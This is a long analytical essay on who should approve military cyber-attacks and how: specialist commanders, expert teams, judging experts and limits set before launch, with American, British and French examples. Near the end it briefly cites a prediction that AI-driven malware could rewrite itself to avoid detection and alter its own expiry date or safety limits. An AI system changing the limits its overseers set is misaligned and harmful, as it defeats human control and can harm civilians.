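Slayton's *What Is a Cyber Warrior?*, a history of American military cyber expertise from 1967 to 2018, helps explain the shortage of technically skilled commanders. It describes a culture that ranked computing, communications and intelligence below combat, as support work. In the 1990s and early 2000s, leaders in these fields tried to raise the fields' standing. They described network operations in terms borrowed from conventional combat, ran exercises to show how much damage an intruder could do, and collected figures on intrusions that might have gone unnoticed without specialists. They also needed the authority to tell combat units to fix their own computers, and career paths that could take a cyber expert to the highest commands.

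Slayton found that attacking enemy networks and responding to intruders gained the status of warfighting fairly easily, while routine work such as patching software and managing passwords did not. This could be a problem for the specialist view, because an officer who rises through attack work may know how to break into a network but know little about how administrators maintain one. In the earlier example of the air base fuel pumps, the danger to the hospital came from a connection that a maintenance company had made.

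Slayton also points out that experts have to persuade others that their claims are true. A commander with no technical knowledge will find those claims harder to judge, because a well-founded assessment can sound the same as one that is merely confident.

In *Leadership of Cyber Warriors*, Conti and Raymond (2011), two Army lieutenant colonels at the US military academy at West Point, had complained about the same culture from experience. They wrote that the Army promoted "the biggest caveman in the tribe", the officer best at carrying heavy things up hills and going without sleep. In their experience, cyber soldiers expected leaders to be at least as bright and technically skilled as the soldiers themselves. One soldier complained of a boss who could not tell a phone number from an IP address, the number that identifies a device on a network.

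Conti and Raymond wanted leaders to assign work by skill, even if that meant a private directing sergeants on a task she knew best. They also wanted commanders to take part in operations. At the time, a company commander's soldiers might work elsewhere in a large headquarters under a different chain of command, which left the commander with little to do except administration. The Army Network Warfare Battalion addressed this by giving its company commanders second jobs in the operational parts of the NSA and Cyber Command. Conti and Raymond also expected leaders to explain military needs to technologists, and technical limits to everyone else.

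### Three levels of knowledge

Supporters of better-educated commanders differ on how much commanders need to know. The *Proceedings* article proposes commanders who are qualified operators, which would require specialist knowledge. Conti and Raymond said that a leader needs technical fluency but not a doctorate. Their examples include how a web server works, how the internet turns a site's name into a numerical address, and how attackers crack passwords by trying every combination. This working knowledge would allow a leader to question specialists and recognise a poor answer, though Conti and Raymond expected cyber leaders to keep learning well beyond the basics.

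Other officers have asked for a general awareness of what cyber operations can and cannot do. Demarest reported in 2023 that Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, wanted commanders to learn what was possible and training centres to include more offensive cyber operations. Another general said that a course in data and digital literacy would become part of every soldier's professional education.

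An example adapted from Conti and Raymond illustrates the differences. A general must decide whether to approve a request to disable a web server that the enemy uses to control malware on her troops' computers. The brief includes the server's address, a report that the tool worked in testing, and a prediction that civilians will not be harmed.

A commander with general awareness knows that cyber-attacks can cross borders and affect bystanders. She asks which country the target server is in, whether the lawyers have reviewed the plan, and whether anyone else could lose service. Her staff reply that the tool will act only on that server. She has no reason to doubt them, so she approves the attack.

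A commander with working knowledge understands that one physical machine can run many virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Dozens of legitimate websites may share the machine with the enemy's site. She asks whether the target is the physical machine or one virtual machine on it, who uses the others, and when the staff last checked. She also asks whether the enemy has a copy of the site elsewhere. If the site could be back within minutes, the attack may bring too little military advantage to justify even modest civilian harm. She can tell whether the staff's replies address her questions and are consistent, but she still has to trust the staff on the technical facts.

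A commander with specialist knowledge can also read the test report and see that the tool works by using up memory, and that the developers tested it on a machine with only one virtual server. On a shared machine, it could use up the memory that neighbouring sites need, even if the operators aimed it correctly. The staff may have answered all her questions honestly without knowing about this flaw. But she will find it only if she has time to read the report and knows this kind of system well.

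In this case, a general with working knowledge could tell that the answer about "this server" was vague, but she would need specialist knowledge to find the defect in the test. A good technical adviser might also have found the defect, but a general who could find it herself would not depend on having such an adviser.

### Objections and replies

Technical skill goes out of date. Conti and Raymond warned that important developments in cyber warfare can happen overnight and that a leader who stops learning soon falls behind. An officer trained on the SEAL pattern might spend several years at a keyboard and approve attacks a decade later. By then the software will have changed, and AI agents may do much of the work the officer learned to do by hand.

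Supporters can reply that some of the experience lasts. Someone who has seen a well-tested tool fail on a live network will probably remember to ask how the test differed from the target. Officers can also keep studying, as Conti and Raymond recommend. But few generals will have time to remain qualified operators. They will probably keep excellent working knowledge from their early tours, but not the specialist knowledge that supporters think commanders need.

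Nobody masters every kind of target, either. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced CYBERCOM 2.0, an overhaul of how Cyber Command develops its forces. According to MeriTalk's *Sutton*, Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy, said in June 2026 that it provides separate paths for experts in industrial control systems, cloud infrastructure, AI and firmware, the software built into devices. An expert in cloud systems who has to approve an attack on a power station's controllers will need help from someone else. The commander of an air wing has the same problem, since the wing flies several types of aircraft and the commander is not an expert in all of them. Knowing one type well still helps the commander to understand what can go wrong with another. Knowing one kind of computer system may help less with others, because they can have little in common, and an expert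 in one may be overconfident about the rest.

A third worry is that technical officers may lack operational judgement. Considine and Rhoades (2016), in *How to Grow a Capable Cyber Officer*, wrote that the vast majority of the Army's new cyber officers came from support branches or had no operational background. The Army's cyber school concentrated on technical skills and gave them nothing like the live-fire exercises in which infantry officers practise command. Considine and Rhoades concluded that most junior cyber officers were not ready to lead operations. Such an officer might predict exactly what a tool would do to a server but misjudge whether the result was worth losing a source of intelligence.

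In Wavell Room's *Leading the Cyber Battle*, Martin Crilly, a British reserve signals officer, drew on published work and interviews with cybersecurity professionals. He found that leaders need technical proficiency to be credible, but he was wary of turning great engineers into adequate leaders.

Neither work recommends putting officers without technical skills in command of cyber units. Considine and Rhoades criticised technical training that leaves out command. They wanted cyber officers to practise command in exercises, sometimes supporting infantry or artillery and sometimes supported by them, and expected future cyber commanders to be tactical experts.

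The hardest objection to answer is that joint commanders direct forces from several services and cannot have learned every specialism. Experience as a pilot qualifies an officer to lead a squadron or an air wing, but the general who orders an air campaign may never have flown. Similarly, nobody expects a president or defence secretary who approves a cyber-attack to train as an operator. The comparison with pilots is therefore a good argument for requiring specialist knowledge of officers who lead cyber units, but a weak one for requiring it of everyone who approves an attack.

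Supporters can still argue that putting specialists in command of the units would improve approvals at higher levels. The *Proceedings* article described a Navy in which enlisted and civilian staff understood the tool, but every officer above them passed on a judgement they could not check. If the unit's commander could check it, the joint commander would hear from an officer who knew enough to find a flaw and had the rank to insist on fixing it.

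### Who commands, and how they train

The most prominent recent appointment went to an officer from outside the cyber field. President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh as head of Cyber Command and the NSA in April 2025, and in December nominated Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, a career special operations officer and deputy commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, to replace him. The administration passed over Cyber Command's deputy commander and the heads of the services' own cyber forces, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* reported.

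Rudd did not claim specialist knowledge. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, he said his most immediate priority would be to immerse himself in the technical expertise of the NSA and Cyber Command, starting by listening to their staff. At his hearing in January 2026, he said he was confident they would give him "great advice", according to The Record's *NSA, Cyber Command nominee defends record during Senate hearing*. He also argued that he had spent decades using what the two organisations produced and combining it with other operations. Senator Angus King asked whether he was "simply a lever puller", frustrated that Rudd would not give his views on deterrence in cyberspace.

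Senator Ron Wyden said he would vote against Rudd and place a hold on the nomination, which forces a formal vote. MeriTalk's *Wyden to Block Confirmation of NSA, CYBERCOM Nominee Rudd* quotes his view that there was "no time for on-the-job learning". Wyden also objected to Rudd's vague answers about the limits on NSA surveillance. The Senate confirmed Rudd 71 to 29 in March, according to ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd Confirmed as USCYBERCOM, NSA Leader*.

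The *Proceedings* article had used special forces as its example of a community that only its own members lead. By that standard, a special operations officer should not command a cyber force. But Rudd's supporters could fairly say that the head of Cyber Command spends much of the time deciding what the force is for and dealing with other commanders, and that Rudd had long experience of both.

Below senior command, the Pentagon is moving towards specialists. Sutton said that CYBERCOM 2.0 replaces a generalist model, in which people mainly met set training requirements, with one in which they build expertise over a whole career. The Pentagon is also developing tests of skill and aptitude to help assign jobs. An officer who enters this system now could reach senior command with far more technical experience than Rudd has, though probably not for many years.

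### The debate over a separate cyber force

Some reformers think the existing services will never produce enough skilled cyber commanders, because the Army, Navy and Air Force each put their own kind of fighting first. In *United States Cyber Force* (2024), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained that officers "with no experience behind a keyboard" were commanding cyber units. It wanted a new service, initially of about 10,000 people, with its own training and promotion system.

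In June 2026 a commission led by the same foundation and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, published a larger plan. Military Times' *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (2026) reports that the service would need at least 20,000 active-duty personnel, plus National Guard members and civilians. Most of the $10 billion to $11 billion budget would come from existing programmes. All uniformed members would be commissioned or warrant officers, which would end the practice of putting skilled enlisted operators under officers who do not know the work. Some experts questioned the idea in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cyber Force With No Enlisted?*.

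A separate service would not necessarily put specialists in charge of approving attacks. The new force would recruit, train and certify people, while Cyber Command would continue to plan and run operations, according to MeriTalk's *Commission Says Standalone Cyber Force Could Launch Within 12 to 18 Months*. The commission also wanted people to be able to spend their whole careers in hands-on technical work and still be promoted, without moving into management or command, as Task & Purpose's *Officers only* reports. This would help the military keep its best operators, but some of them might never command. A service that wanted specialist commanders would have to persuade some of its best technical people to give up the work they joined to do.

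Opponents expect a new service to bring more bureaucracy and confusion. Rudd told the Senate that it might distract from current threats and that existing reforms needed time to work. *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in June a Senate committee narrowly rejected Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to use the annual defence bill to create the service under the Army. The House passed its version of the bill, but a Senate motion to begin debate failed in July for unrelated reasons. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had still not taken up the bill by early November. Congress had also ordered a study of a separate service by the National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology. That study was still under way in June.

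### Do technically trained commanders decide better?

The evidence for specialist commanders is mostly testimony. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies interviewed more than 75 serving and retired officers with leadership experience in cyber operations. Several said that Cyber Command's 2018 certification of all 133 of its teams as fully staffed and trained was hollow, because the command had moved a limited number of capable people from team to team. A retired Navy captain complained of the wide use of "non-cyber personnel in cyber leadership positions". These officers knew the units well, and their accounts are good evidence of a shortage of skill. But many of them had a professional interest in raising the status of cyber work, and the foundation was arguing for a new military service.

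The testimony also provides little evidence about decisions to attack. The *Proceedings* article gives no cases or figures for the harms it lists, Conti and Raymond rely on their own experience of leading technical soldiers, and Crilly's interviews are about what makes a leader credible. None of them compares the decisions of technically trained commanders with those of other commanders facing similar choices. The case for generalists is no better supported, since Rudd offered the Senate his own career as evidence. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to study real operations, and a bad approval may never become public.

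An armed force could run an exercise to test whether operator training helps commanders judge attack plans. Commanders with and without the training would review the same plans, some sound and some with hidden flaws such as the misleading memory test, and could question the same staff. The examiners would need to count the sound plans each group rejected as well as the flaws it found, because a commander could avoid approving a bad plan by rejecting every plan.

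## The case for relying on an expert team

Commanders already rely on engineers, lawyers and surgeons whose work they could not do themselves. An army engineer, for example, works out whether a bridge will carry a tank, and the general decides whether to send the tanks across. Supporters of expert teams see no reason to treat a cyber-attack differently. They want the commander to have working knowledge and expect the team to supply the rest.

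Those who favor relying on an expert team can add that a specialist commander would need the team almost as much, since nobody masters every kind of target. A commander who once wrote exploits would still have to take someone else's word about a hospital's backup power. The philosopher John Hardwig made the general point in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), citing a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. He concluded that trusting an expert is sometimes more rational than thinking a matter through alone.

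Someone also has to decide whether a cyber-attack is worth making, and the people who build the tools may not be the best judges. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint Force Air Component Commanders*, Major General Larry Broadwell and Major John Stanley urge air commanders to put cyber experts in their planning teams from the start. Broadwell is a pilot who became deputy commander of the Air Force's cyber organisation, and Stanley is a career cyber officer. They also write that cyber operators need "non-cyber champions" who can explain the risks of "doing cyber for cyber's sake". They think the commander's main job is to specify the military result he or she wants.

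### What each member vouches for

The team is useful only if each member is responsible for something specific. The table shows a typical division of the work, with invented examples of the doubts each person should report.

| Member | What he or she vouches for | A doubt to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target analyst | The system serves the enemy's forces, and these are its known connections | The network map is three months old |
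| Developer and testers | The tool works under the listed conditions | Nobody has tried it on the target's software version |
| Operator | The team has the access it needs and can carry out the plan | The stolen password may expire before the attack |
| Intelligence officer | This is the spying that the attack would end | The server is the only source on the enemy's air defences |
| Lawyer | The plan is lawful on the facts that the others have supplied | The harm estimate leaves out a clinic |
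| Planner | The effect serves the commander's aim and does not collide with other operations | An ally is using the same server |

Most American commanders borrow their cyber experts. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Cyber Command places a group of planners and specialists in each major regional or functional headquarters, where they work with the commander's staff and can call on Cyber Command for more help. Other cyber headquarters advise on whether a proposed course of action is feasible. Commanders, planners and operators must consult lawyers before and during an operation. Williams wanted the specialists placed in the sections that run operations and write plans, and not only in intelligence and communications, where cyber experts usually came from.

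A planner should compare the developer's list of assumptions with the target file, which records the hardware and software that intelligence has found, and tell the commander about anything that does not match or that nobody can confirm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a commander "never has perfect or even optimal situational awareness" of cyberspace and should weigh the risk from missing information. That advice depends on the planner reporting the gaps, and a commander who sees only the summary cannot tell whether the planner did.

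Several people can stop or limit an operation. The commander can withdraw approval. An operator who sees that the attack will clearly break the law must stop it if possible. The lawyer can only advise, but few commanders would want to explain afterwards why they ignored a written objection. Other agencies can delay or narrow an operation, as they did with Glowing Symphony.

### Approval in three countries

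American presidents have differed over how many people should have a say in cyber operations. President Obama's classified 2012 directive required several agencies to approve significant operations, according to former officials cited by the Congressional Research Service (2023). The first Trump administration replaced it in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, also classified. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the 2018 memorandum as a delegation of the defence secretary's powers, meant to let Cyber Command act faster. Congress had already required notice of the use of cyber weapons and quarterly briefings on cyber operations in its defence act for the 2018 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

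Outsiders can see less of the system than they once could. The Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their cyber manual in December 2022 and restricted it to people with a defence identity card, DefenseScoop reported. The second Trump administration planned to re-examine the 2018 memorandum as part of its new cyber strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, quoting the news site Nextgov/FCW.

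The administration has been more open about a civilian scheme. An August 2026 White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, lets private companies attack foreign criminal groups under federal control. Two directors run the programme, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* explains that the directors must approve every package of operations in writing, and that a company must stop at once and notify the Department of Justice if it exceeds the approved limits. Although the programme is for law enforcement rather than war, it follows the design that supporters of expert teams favour, in which technical people do the work and officials set the limits.

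Britain combines its experts in one organisation, the National Cyber Force, created in 2020. The force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes how it draws staff from the armed forces, the defence ministry's scientific laboratory, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Secret Intelligence Service, which recruits and runs agents. Reviewers consider each proposal in several stages, assessing whether it is feasible, how it would work, and its benefits and risks. The force says that it is always clear who must sign off at each point, and that it learns from unapproved proposals too. The foreign and defence secretaries are jointly accountable for its work. An independent commissioner reviews the use of some of its legal powers, and a committee of Parliament oversees it.

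Some of this is changing. *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain has been bringing its military cyber and electronic warfare units together in what is now the Defence Cyber and EM Force. In the same collection, a serving National Cyber Force official argues that the 2023 principles remain valuable but must evolve to avoid becoming irrelevant or too constraining by the 2030s.

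France uses a targeting process designed for cyber operations, under the responsibility of the commander-in-chief of the armed forces, with operational staff and specialist legal advisers taking part. To meet its duty of precaution, the defence ministry consults technical experts who work under its cyber commander and have special training in cyber weapons. The ministry published these arrangements in September 2019, and the NATO centre CCDCOE has reproduced them in *National position of France (2019)*. Delerue, Desforges and Géry (2019) add in *A Close Look at France's New Military Cyber Strategy* that lawyers review every operation beforehand and that, under French doctrine, political leaders should consider all the risks when they decide. In its 2025–26 session, the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, heard that the cyber command was still responsible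 for cyber operations.

The French ministry's practice goes further than the advice of the Tallinn experts, who wanted technical advisers only where feasible. All three countries leave some decisions to people who need no technical background, such as a British minister or an American defence secretary. These accounts come from the governments themselves, so although they are good evidence of what governments consider adequate, they don't reliably show how well these arrangements work.

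### Putting it in plain words

In January 2020 the ICRC brought experts together in Geneva to discuss how armed forces could avoid harming civilians in cyber operations. Mačák and Lawson summarise the advice in *Avoiding civilian harm during military cyber operations*. The experts discussed technical limits on malware, but pointed out that in some operations people take direct control of the target system instead. In those operations, safety depends mostly on how the force makes its decisions. At every stage, states should draw on expertise from a wide range of sources and put it into "straightforward language for the relevant decision makers".

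Translating expert advice into plain language can remove the experts' doubt. In 1961 American staff officers assessed the plan to land exiles in Cuba that became the Bay of Pigs invasion. Peter Wyden recounts in *Bay of Pigs* (1979) that the general in charge of the assessment thought the chance of success was about 30 per cent. The paper that went to President Kennedy gave the plan a "fair chance", which a reader could easily take as encouragement. Kennedy could have understood a percentage without military training, and it would have been harder to misread.

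In 2018, the US Army tried a version of the expert team at a much lower level. For its third annual Cyber Blitz experiment, planners attached extra cyber staff to an infantry brigade of the 10th Mountain Division to see what support a brigade might use in about 2025. The brigade's deputy commander, Lieutenant Colonel John Newman, told C4ISRNET that new capabilities would be useless without people to plan and carry out their use and inform the leaders. He wanted to know if the cyber team was stuck, just as he would want to know that an infantry company had met heavy resistance, so that he could start on another plan, but he did not need "the wire diagrams of where all the computers are". He and his colleagues also told the organisers which information they thought should go to commanders and which should stay with the cyber operators.

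Cyber Blitz is encouraging evidence that an infantry officer can follow a cyber operation and fit it into a battle. It is weaker evidence that the officer can judge whether to approve one, because Newman was talking about progress and timing, and a commander who knows how far a team has got may still not know that its map of the target is wrong.

More commanders will soon be in Newman's position. The Army now has a cyber battalion whose teams move with ground units. In September 2026 the Navy asked companies for offensive cyber tools that it could launch from ships, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Seeks Edge Offensive Cyber Capabilities from Industry*. These officers may have less support than a headquarters does. In *US Military Legal Doctrine and the Emerging Wartime Cyber Environment*, Bobenrieth and Watts describe a military lawyer less than a year out of law school who was the only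 legal adviser to a corps operations centre during a three-week exercise. They expect this to become more common in war because an enemy with better sensors will find it easier to hit a large headquarters.

### Judging an expert without being one

A commander who cannot do the team's work may also be unable to tell whether the team does it well. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) describes a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no reliable opinion of her own. She can check their "exoteric" statements, but not their "esoteric" ones, which only someone with their knowledge could assess. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she could use: how each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree, how people qualified to judge them rate them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right. He thought this evidence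 would sometimes justify a choice, though by no means always.

Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when they reach their conclusions separately. Suppose a general thinks it equally likely that a target network is isolated or connected to something else. An analyst reports "isolated" 90 per cent of the time when the network is isolated and 30 per cent of the time when it is connected. That report is three times as likely if the network is isolated, so the general should now be 75 per cent sure that it is. A second analyst with the same accuracy, working separately and reporting the same thing, would raise that to 90 per cent. If the second analyst has read the first one's report and always endorses it, the general should remain 75 per cent sure. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence.

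David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that this is too strict. Someone who adopts another person's opinion may have chosen carefully whom to follow, and that choice is also evidence. His reply partly applies in a headquarters, where an experienced operator may know which analysts deserve trust. But cyber teams are small, and few people have clearance to see the plan. If six people sign a plan and all of them relied on the same network map, the general has six opinions that all depend on whether that map is accurate.

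An expert's record is often the best evidence available to a novice. Goldman pointed out that someone who could never calculate the date of an eclipse can still check the prediction by looking up on the day. Before Glowing Symphony, the task force built such a record by deleting ISIS files on shared servers while leaving the neighbouring files alone. Much less evidence of this kind exists on other questions. The National Cyber Force says that it may be relatively easy to tell whether a piece of technology has stopped working, but harder to measure the effect on the adversary. A force also carries out few attacks of the same kind, and its people change jobs. Outside researchers cannot supply the missing evidence because, as MacColl and colleagues complain, they have almost no primary evidence about British operations.

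The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only its experts can tell who else is an expert. He argues that outsiders can still find good advice there, but that people with poor judgement may choose poor advisers, whose advice makes their judgement worse. A general who promotes the officers whose briefings sound right to him could end up with a staff that shares his mistakes. Cyber operations are only partly a cognitive island, since anyone can see whether a website has gone down.

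Commanders should find it easier to learn what their advisers want. Operators who have spent a year getting into a network will want to use it, while intelligence officers who are reading its traffic will want it left alone. If both groups recommend an attack, their agreement means more than either group's opinion alone. Putting them under one commander, as Britain has done, helps them share what they know but gives both groups a reason to please the same boss. Contractors have money at stake. Under the American scheme for private companies, the government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company can lose if it breaks the rules. The bond gives the company a reason to take care, but also to keep quiet about mistakes. Secrecy makes it hard to find a knowledgeable person with no stake. Even the British collection of outside research had funding from the National Cyber Force.

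The last kind of evidence is how an expert responds to objections. A novice who cannot follow a technical argument can still notice when one side has no answer to the other. Goldman conceded that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice in debate. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), suggested better signs, such as whether an expert keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it, without answering their points. A general could notice this, but only if somebody first raises the technical objection, and in a small team everyone in the room may have helped write the plan.

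### What can go wrong inside the team

Even honest and able specialists can all miss the same thing. Those who trained together on office networks, for example, may all overlook a contractor who connects to a fuel pump from home, and they won't discover the omission by talking to each other.

Team members can also feel pressure to agree. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to Kennedy, opposed the Bay of Pigs landing in private and later blamed himself for saying so little in the decisive meetings. The psychologist Irving Janis used the episode as a leading example of "groupthink", in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve its unity. The operator Neil faced a simpler kind of pressure, from people who outranked him. He felt he had to tell them that his attack would work, so he did.

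When specialists divide the work, some checks can also end up being nobody's responsibility. Suppose the developer says that the tool works on version 4 of the target's software, the analyst says that the server belongs to the enemy, and the lawyer says that the plan is lawful if the tool affects only that server. All three are right, but the server runs version 5, on which the tool behaves differently, and nobody was assigned to compare the versions. The commander approves the attack because all three experts signed, although each signed only for their own part. A rule about who signs at each stage, like the National Cyber Force's, does not prevent this unless one named person is also responsible for the whole prediction of what the attack will do.

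### How supporters reply

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan. It raises the objections that a novice needs to hear, and the commander can then judge how the planners answer them. To be useful, it has to start from the raw intelligence and draw its own map. Its members should also believe their own objections. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that groups with a member who really disagreed produced more and better ideas than groups with a member assigned to disagree. A commander would therefore do better to find an analyst who already dislikes the plan than to appoint one to oppose it.

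Recording dissent takes little effort. Those who disagree write their reasons in a few lines under their own names, and nobody may edit them before the commander reads them. This prevents the people who summarise the brief from leaving out or softening doubts. It also creates a record, which the team can add to by writing down its forecasts as percentages before each operation and later comparing them with what happened. After a few years, a commander could look up how often "90 per cent" had come true. Independent reviewers, such as the British commissioner, do not depend on the force for promotion, though a reviewer of legal powers may be no better than the commander at finding a technical flaw.

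All of this takes time. In War on the Rocks' *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is*, a cyber operator with 20 years' experience recalls a Friday afternoon when special forces needed help within 30 minutes to find an American hostage whose captors were about to move her. He blames layers of approval and testing for making such help come too late, and wants to give authority to people who can act at once. His example is persuasive for spying, because finding a person breaks nothing, but much less so for an attack on a shared network, because 30 minutes would not be enough to discover who else uses it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance for targets that may appear suddenly, and a red team could do its work then too.

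### Five questions for a briefing

Imagine a general with no technical training whose staff want to attack the computer that schedules trains at a rail yard the enemy uses to move ammunition. The operators propose to scramble the timetable for two days, and the general has half an hour with them.

The general might begin by asking, "What has to be true at the target for this to work as it did in your tests, and what have you not confirmed?" A good answer is specific: "Four things have to be true, and we confirmed three of them last week. We don't know the database version. If we've guessed wrong, the tool will probably do nothing, but in one test out of ten it crashed the whole machine." The general can then ask what a crash would do to the trains, even if she doesn't know what a database is. A bad answer is that the tool has been thoroughly tested and the team is confident.

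Next she asks, "Who else relies on this computer, and how did you find out?" If the staff answer that it is a military system, she learns only how they classify it, not who uses it. A better answer would be that about a third of the trains are civilian, that some carry heating oil to a town with ten days' supply in its tanks, and that the staff know this from the timetable and from an analyst who has studied the railway for six years. If the analyst adds that nobody knows whether the signals take data from the same computer, that is the most useful part of the briefing. A failed signal could cause a collision, so she should not approve the attack until someone finds out.

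To find out whether she has more than one opinion, the commander can ask, "Who has checked this without using your map, and where did they disagree?" "Everyone has signed off" is a bad answer for the reasons Goldman gave. A good answer identifies who checked and how their estimate differed: "A team at another headquarters started from the raw data and put the chance of the problem spreading to the next yard at one in five. We say one in twenty, and their analyst is on the line." She cannot work out which figure is right, but she can ask each side what the other has overlooked. If neither persuades her, she can decide whether the attack would still be worth making at one in five.

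When the commander asks how the team's earlier forecasts turned out, she should distrust an unbroken run of success. A team that keeps proper records might say: "We've made eleven forecasts like this. Eight were right. Twice the system came back much sooner than we expected, and once we never found out. We could check for harm to civilians in only four cases." That answer should give her some confidence that the computer will go down, less that it will stay down for two days, and very little that civilians won't be harmed.

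Last, the general needs to know what would make the team stop, who can give the order and how long stopping would take. A promise to monitor the situation closely doesn't give her this information. A useful answer would be: "The shift leader stops if a signal fails or if anything changes at the next yard, and she doesn't need your permission. But after the first forty seconds we can't call the attack back. We can only restore the timetable from our copy, which takes about three hours." The general then knows that trains could run on a false timetable for about three hours and that nobody, including her, could prevent it.

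## The case for limits set before launch

In the rail-yard example, nobody could call the attack back after the first forty seconds. From then on, anything that protected the trains would have to be in the software already, or in the choice of when and where to launch it. Supporters of limits set before launch think most attacks by autonomous software are like this. They argue that commanders exercise control mainly by setting those limits, and that what commanders know or do while the software runs matters much less.

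One reason to set limits before launch is that cyber tools can act too fast for a person to approve each decision. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, cites Tutelage, an American defensive tool that inspects three million packets (small blocks of data) every second. American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

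Wood (2026), a philosopher, argues that people can control a weapon without watching it work. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature even though the thermostat switches the heating on and off. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be only in the policy loop. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander who sends it out at night, far from farms and building sites, deals with this weakness in advance, much as armies already do with anti-tank mines.

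Wood attaches two conditions. The people who deploy the weapon must be competent, meaning they know its weaknesses and can foresee roughly what it will do. The weapon must also not learn in the field, because it could then depart from the rules they wrote. His example also depends on the commander knowing where the bulldozers are, but in a computer network the equivalent of a bulldozer may be a machine that nobody has mapped.

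### Limits inside the software

Developers can restrict a tool to an exact target configuration. The tool checks the operating system, the software version and perhaps the hardware serial number, and does nothing unless they all match. Researchers at IBM took this further with DeepLocker, experimental malware that stays inactive until it recognises a chosen trigger, such as a face, a voice or a location.

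If the enemy updates the software the night before the attack, the match fails and the attack doesn't run. Civilians are safe, but the operation is wasted, so planners have a reason to loosen the match. A loose match is dangerous because a configuration usually identifies a type of machine, not its owner. The company that supplied the enemy's rail yard may have sold the same scheduling system to a civilian railway. A serial number would distinguish the two systems, but only if intelligence staff have found it.

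A restriction to an address range prevents the tool from acting on any machine whose network address is not on a list. Picturing the range as a line on a map is a little misleading, because the same address can belong to different machines. Internet providers reassign addresses, so one that belonged to a military server last month may now belong to an online shop. Private networks also reuse the same internal addresses, so if someone carries an infected laptop from a barracks to a clinic, the tool may find permitted addresses there too. Harm can also spread outside the range even if the code stays within it. In the earlier example of the fuel pumps, a tool that never left the pumps' control network could still have shut down the hospital's generators.

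An expiry date makes the tool stop or delete itself at a set time. The tool relies on the infected machine's clock, which may be wrong. Expiry also doesn't undo damage the tool has already done, such as wiping a disk. A very early date reduces the risk to civilians, but the tool may expire before it reaches the target.

A remote shut-off lets operators stop an attack by sending a command, but only if they have a working connection and enough time. A closed network does not provide a connection, and the enemy can cut one that exists. A tool that finishes in a fraction of a second leaves no time to send the command. Developers can instead make the tool run only while it keeps receiving permission. Losing contact then stops the attack, which is usually safer. But a tool that stops halfway through changing a power station's settings could leave the equipment in a worse state than if it had finished.

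For software that uses AI, the lawyers Coco and Dias suggest further limits, such as shutting the software down when a safety feature degrades and requiring a minimum level of accuracy before it acts. An accuracy threshold helps only if the software's estimate of its own accuracy is still reliable in a network unlike those it trained on. Developers must also keep the limits where the software cannot change them. Deeks quotes a prediction that future malware could rewrite itself to avoid detection, and such a program might also change its expiry date. Another question is what permissions to give AI agents.

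Combining several limits helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a configuration check and an address list each fail once in a hundred uses. If the failures are unrelated, they will fail together only once in ten thousand uses. But if the developers based both on the same mistaken intelligence file, they may fail together about once in a hundred uses.

### Testing and legal review

Before launch, testers can build a copy of the target and run the tool against it. But a tool that fails 3 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a hundred tests in a row, so a hundred clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of around 3 per cent. Even that figure applies only if the copy resembles the real network, and testers can't include connections they don't know about.

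Lawyers also review the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty binds states outside the treaty, such as the United States, though the US reviews weapons under its own policy. The duty covers software that a state intends to use for attacks, and a reviewed weapon must be reviewed again if a modification changes what it does.

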